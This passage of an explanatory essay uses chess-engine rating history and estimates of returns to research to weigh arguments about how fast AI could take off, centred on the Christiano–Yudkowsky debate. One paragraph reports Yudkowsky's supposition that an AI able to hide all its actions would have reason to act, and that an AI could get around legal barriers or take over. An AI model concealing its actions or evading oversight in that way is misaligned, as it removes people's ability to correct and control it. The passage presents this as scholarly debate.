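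The best program on the SSDF list in 1997 was rated 2418. Even on the cautious estimate, a PC program at 2850 would have been about 430 points ahead of it, roughly the same lead as Deep Blue's.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned how much of such a gap comes from better software. He distinguished general improvements from changes that help only because computers have become more powerful. He proposed two tests and offered up to $10,000 for carrying them out well. One measures how little computation a new engine needs to beat an old engine on the old engine's hardware. The other measures how much computation an old engine needs to beat a new one on the new engine's hardware. If programmers had mainly been adapting to bigger machines, the new engine's advantage would be much larger in the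 second test.

Hippke ran an old engine, Rebel 6.0, on a modern machine, but it lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish, which showed that the gap was large but not how large. Comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, worked better. The old version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the new one. A good PC in 2021 was only eight times as fast as one in 2013, and that speedup closed 189 rating points of the gap. Hardware therefore explained half of the 379-point difference on CCRL, or 30% of the 631-point difference in Stockfish's own tests, and software explained the rest. The comparison was limited to fast games and to eight years of a single project.

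The main objection to these experiments is that modern programs were developed using modern hardware. Stockfish's developers accept or reject changes after playing huge numbers of test games on a network of volunteers' computers. A programmer in 1997 could not have run those tests, so part of Stockfish 8's advantage on a 1997 PC comes from knowledge that required later hardware. Christiano wanted to exclude such knowledge, or at least measure its effect. A related problem is that Hippke kept memory constant in the 2020 experiment, which may overstate how well the old machines would have performed. A commenter on Christiano's post also pointed out that NNUE needs more memory than a 1997 PC had. Hippke later found that memory size made little difference to Stockfish, but that test used a modern computer.

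A participant in *The future of computer chess*, a 2025 forum discussion, took a much stricter view, arguing that a true software advance should fit into the 64 kilobytes of an early chess computer and that anything larger may really be hardware progress. That rule would exclude nearly every modern engine. It is a reasonable test of what a 1980s programmer could have achieved, but too strict for judging how good today's programming is.

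### The slowdown after 2020

The SSDF's top rating was 3573 at the end of 2020, 3578 in 2021, 3581 in 2022 and 3586 in 2023, when the association closed the list. It rose 13 points in those three years, compared with about 160 at the long-run rate. Leela Chess Zero, running on a graphics card, took over first place in 2022, but the top rating rose only three points that year despite the change of program and hardware.

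Extending the 1984 to 2007 trend to 2023 gives a rating of 3842. The last leader was 256 points below that, or 4.5 years behind. Rybka 3 had been ahead of the trend by about the same amount.

Draws must account for some of this, since they limit how far a clearly better engine can rise above its strongest rivals. Faster computers also help less than they used to. In Hippke's table, the last doubling of Stockfish 8's search added 14 points, whereas the SSDF once estimated that doubling clock speed added 70.

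The comparison is more favorable on CCRL's rating list. In *Progress over the last 18 years*, a December 2024 discussion on the TalkChess forum, Banks noted that Stockfish 17 was 950 points above Spike 1.1, which had won CCRL's first amateur championship in 2006. That is 53 points a year on a list meant to hold hardware constant. But Spike was not the best engine in 2006. Grace gives that year's leader, Rybka 1.1, a CCRL rating of 2892, and the gain from there to Stockfish's 3640 is about 42 points a year. This figure is approximate because CCRL has since adjusted its rating methods, but it is well above Crafty's 24 points a year, which suggests that programmers were not running out of ideas over the period as a whole.

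Participants in the same discussion expected slower gains. One guessed that the next 50 points would take two years. Another extrapolated from charts of draw rates and estimated that an engine would become unbeatable at around 4200. That number is speculative, but some ceiling is likely, because no opponent can outscore an engine that never loses. Many testers now start games from openings that favor one side, which produces fewer draws and wider rating gaps. Ratings from such games can keep rising after results from the normal starting position have nearly stopped changing, so they do not continue the SSDF's series.

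## What chess implies about the speed of AI takeoff

AI Impacts studied chess because smooth progress in past technologies would be a reason to expect a gradual AI takeoff. Progress in technology seldom jumps far ahead of its trend. Chess was one area of AI where people suspected such a jump, but the Swedish rating list shows none equal to ten years of progress at the usual rate. A sudden leap by advanced AI would then be an exception, and anyone who predicts one should explain why AI will differ from chess and from most other technologies.

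### How rare large jumps are

AI Impacts claims only that the frequency of past jumps in its cases can act as "a baseline for our expectations about AI", which evidence about AI itself can then raise or lower. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) calls this base rate "extremely low" and says the group knew of no compelling argument for raising it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The article leaves the question open because many people who have thought about it disagree.

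Large jumps look much rarer when counted per year than when counted per trend. AI Impacts found one large and robust jump per thousand years of trend, which puts the chance in any single year at about 0.1%. But it also found at least one such jump in 12 of its 38 trends, and these jumps supplied 14% of all progress in an average trend. The yearly rate is useful for predicting next year, but the other two figures are more relevant to whether AI will leap at any point on its way past human ability, because that covers many years and a great deal of progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, given how AI Impacts chose its trends, but they still make the first premise weaker than "extremely low" suggests.

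Progress can also speed up sharply without any single large jump. AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity in land speed records when it measured them against linear progress across all records. But soon after the first jet-propelled car, the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, so one year brought as much progress as 91 years had before. An AI takeoff like that would feel sudden. Chess did not speed up this way either. Progress on the Swedish list stayed near 55 to 60 points a year for decades and then slowed.

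Chess is one of only two AI cases in the collection. The other is image recognition, where the neural network AlexNet made a famous advance in 2012. That advance was also less than ten years ahead of trend, though the earlier trend covered only two years. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance of a jump in the next trend: (jumps seen + 1) / (trends seen + 2). This is 1/2 before any evidence and 1/4 after two trends without a jump. If the SSDF had tested Deep Blue and found it ten years ahead of trend, the estimate would be 1/2 again.

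### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued from how people develop technology instead of counting past jumps. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, which would already be far outside normal experience.

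His basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would also transform the world, with almost the same effect on growth and military power. And if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to spend half as much on a system that would merely transform it.

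Humans and chimpanzees are a difficult case for this view, because they have similar brains but very different effects on the world. Christiano answered that evolution did not optimize chimpanzees for usefulness. A process that optimizes one quantity tends to improve it steadily, while other quantities can change abruptly. AI developers will optimize for usefulness, so he expects it to rise steadily. Chess fits this account well, because programmers wanted engines that won games, and ratings measure how well engines do that.

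Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden takeoff, went through the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written discussion. He argued that human evolution shows what is possible, whatever evolution selected for. A fairly small number of genetic changes turned a brain suited to a chimpanzee's life into one that could eventually design nuclear plants. AI developers could come across a similar change that brings a great many abilities at once. Chess has little bearing on this possibility, because a stronger chess engine still only plays chess.

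They also disagreed about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Yudkowsky pointed out that it added only a little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano replied that such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers, and that the jump amounts to only a few years of progress. Deep Blue is a similar case, because its strength came largely from a big purchase of computation. Christiano expects developers to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI becomes that powerful, so that nobody can get far ahead by outspending the rest. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if an industry that had spent $100 billion on research in its whole history suddenly spent $1 trillion in one year.

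Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky overestimated how far AlphaZero was ahead of the trend. The chess results support him, since AlphaZero was less than a year ahead of the long-run trend, or about five years ahead at most.

### Steady ratings and sudden effects

Even if AI improves at a constant rate, people may experience the result as sudden. In chess, how sudden it seems depends on whether one looks at all human players or at a single player.

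Chess programs moved slowly through the human range, taking about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the highest human rating. AI Impacts puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. A 1957 program was already at about 800, and Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list in 2006. The start date is weak because it rests on Moravec's unsourced figure. The end date assumes that the Swedish and human scales agree, and an error of 100 points would move it by about two years. Neither problem is large enough to reduce the crossing from decades to months. The result also fits Christiano's prediction to Yudkowsky that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks.

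The change happened faster for an individual player. The table applies the rating formula to an engine that plays an opponent of fixed strength and gains 54 points a year, the long-run rate on the Swedish list.

| Engine's expected score | Rating gain needed | Years at 54 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 25% to 75% | 382 | 7 |
| From 10% to 90% | 763 | 14 |
| From 1% to 99% | 1,597 | 30 |

A grandmaster against whom the engine scores 1% would notice almost nothing at first, because the engine gains only about 0.3 points per hundred games each year. When the two are equal, it gains nearly 8, so the grandmaster's results change 25 times as fast even though the engine is improving no faster. Someone who wants the best move can switch from consulting the grandmaster to consulting the engine on a single date, as soon as the engine is stronger. In a field where AI improves ten times as fast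 relative to people, its score against them would rise from 10% to 90% in less than a year and a half.

However, this change could have been predicted years ahead from the rating trend. At the end of 1996, the top rating on the Swedish SSDF list was 2337 and had been rising by 58.8 points a year. At that rate it would have passed Kasparov's peak of 2851 in autumn 2005, and it did so in 2006. A forecaster in 1996 would have used slightly different figures, because Kasparov was then rated 2795 and SSDF ratings were about 100 points higher until they were cut in 2000. Those figures give a date of early 2003, about three years too early, which is still a useful forecast for something seven to ten years away. The trend would not have predicted the result of the 1997 match, because it was based on programs running on home computers and IBM was not using one.

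Christiano proposed this kind of forecast for AI in general. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he expects AI output in each field to rise gradually until it matches human output. Because AI output grows faster than human output, growth in total output picks up noticeably around the time the two match, when AI's share is no longer small. He would then estimate the time to takeoff from how long AI needs to double its impact, and guessed about a year rather than weeks.

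Yudkowsky's main objection is that smooth progress in a technology need not have smooth effects. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 divides the number of neutrons by about 22,000, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies it by about as much, though the two reactors are physically almost the same. He also gave an example from AI, in which a system that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait, while one that can hide everything has a reason to act. He expects laws and bureaucracy to hold back the economic effects of weaker systems, so the world economy could stay on trend until an AI was strong enough to get around those barriers.

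A forecaster who tracked the multiplication factor would see it approach 1, but would also need to know that 1 was the value that mattered. In chess, everyone knew the number to watch for was the best human player's rating. Nobody knows the equivalent number at which AI could hide its actions completely or do research without people. Trend lines are therefore much better at predicting when AI will reach a given score than what will happen when it does.

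Christiano answered that the effects should have forerunners too. If one AI could improve itself enormously in a day, a system some years earlier could have done so in a month, and that earlier system would have taken off first. He also complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted too little. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two. Christiano guessed that it would earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its revenue annually. Since Yudkowsky's view allows for smooth progress before the final leap, a smooth record in chess counts only slightly against it.

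### When AI does the research

People, not earlier engines, designed each new chess engine. Even AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, used methods people had invented. If advanced AI takes over the work of designing AI, better AI could speed up research, which would produce still better AI. Chess never had this feedback, so its smooth history cannot show what effect it would have.

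It can help with a narrower question, which is how quickly improvements become harder to find. Erdil and colleagues studied this for Stockfish with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced for economic growth:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, I is the research effort spent on it, and θ is a constant. A larger λ means extra effort speeds up progress more, and a larger β means progress gets harder more quickly as the software improves. The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research. When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort.

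Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and each improvement takes less time than the last without any new hardware. If r is below 1, each improvement takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant.

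For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 0.392 and β at 0.476, which makes r 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. This is only about 1.2 standard errors below 1, so the data do not rule out acceleration. Under the central estimate, each doubling of efficiency would take 6% longer than the one before. If r were two standard errors higher, at 1.125, and β stayed the same, each doubling would take about 4% less time than the one before. Progress would then become dramatically faster only after many doublings, so even an r above 1 is compatible with a takeoff that begins slowly.

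The measure of research effort is a bigger concern than the standard error. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, Stockfish's volunteer testing network. This mostly measures computation and leaves out how many people were working on the engine or how good their ideas were. In the feedback argument, the stock of computers is fixed, so a return that came from adding test machines would not carry over. Progress may also increase testing, if volunteers offer more computing time when progress looks promising. Erdil and colleagues found a statistically significant link between tests and progress (p = 0.004), but they regard the evidence as weak because they could not correct for this problem.

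The estimate of r also depends on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4, nearly three times the main estimate and well into the range where progress accelerates. But this method works only when both quantities have been growing steadily for long enough, and Erdil and colleagues consider it misleading here.

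They made rougher estimates for four other kinds of software, measuring effort by the number of people publishing research in each field. SAT solvers look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming is a widely used method of optimization. The interval for Stockfish comes from its standard error.

| Field | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
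| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

Stockfish has the lowest estimate, 0.83, and by far the best data. The other four estimates are all above 1, but each rests on a single figure for average progress and very broad starting assumptions, and only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. Computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, are closer to modern AI than chess engines are. Anyone asking whether AI research could accelerate itself should probably give those two estimates some weight despite the poor data, and should not be reassured by Stockfish's low estimate.

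### From one game to general AI

Chess is a single task with an unusually clean score, and even that score has limits. In their discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano both doubted that Elo ratings remain reliable far above human level, where only a few top programs play each other. Yudkowsky asked what one would put on the vertical axis of a graph of general AI progress. Christiano suggested the computation needed to do a fixed task, or the quality of the work that fixed resources can produce. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four measures of AI capability. For each measure, Epoch fitted several curves to past data, including a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and checked how well each predicted results held back from the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models (models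 that work through a problem at length before answering).

The Swedish chess list shows no such lasting acceleration. Epoch AI looked for a change of pace and AI Impacts looked for a single large jump, so general AI could show no large jump and still be accelerating. When progress is faster, AI takes less time to cross the human range, which leaves less time to act on a forecast. Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development, since a new type of model can also raise the pace. In 2021, Christiano proposed that the sign of such feedback would be AI that makes the entire field of AI research move twice as fast. The next doubling of speed might then take six months, and the one after that three.
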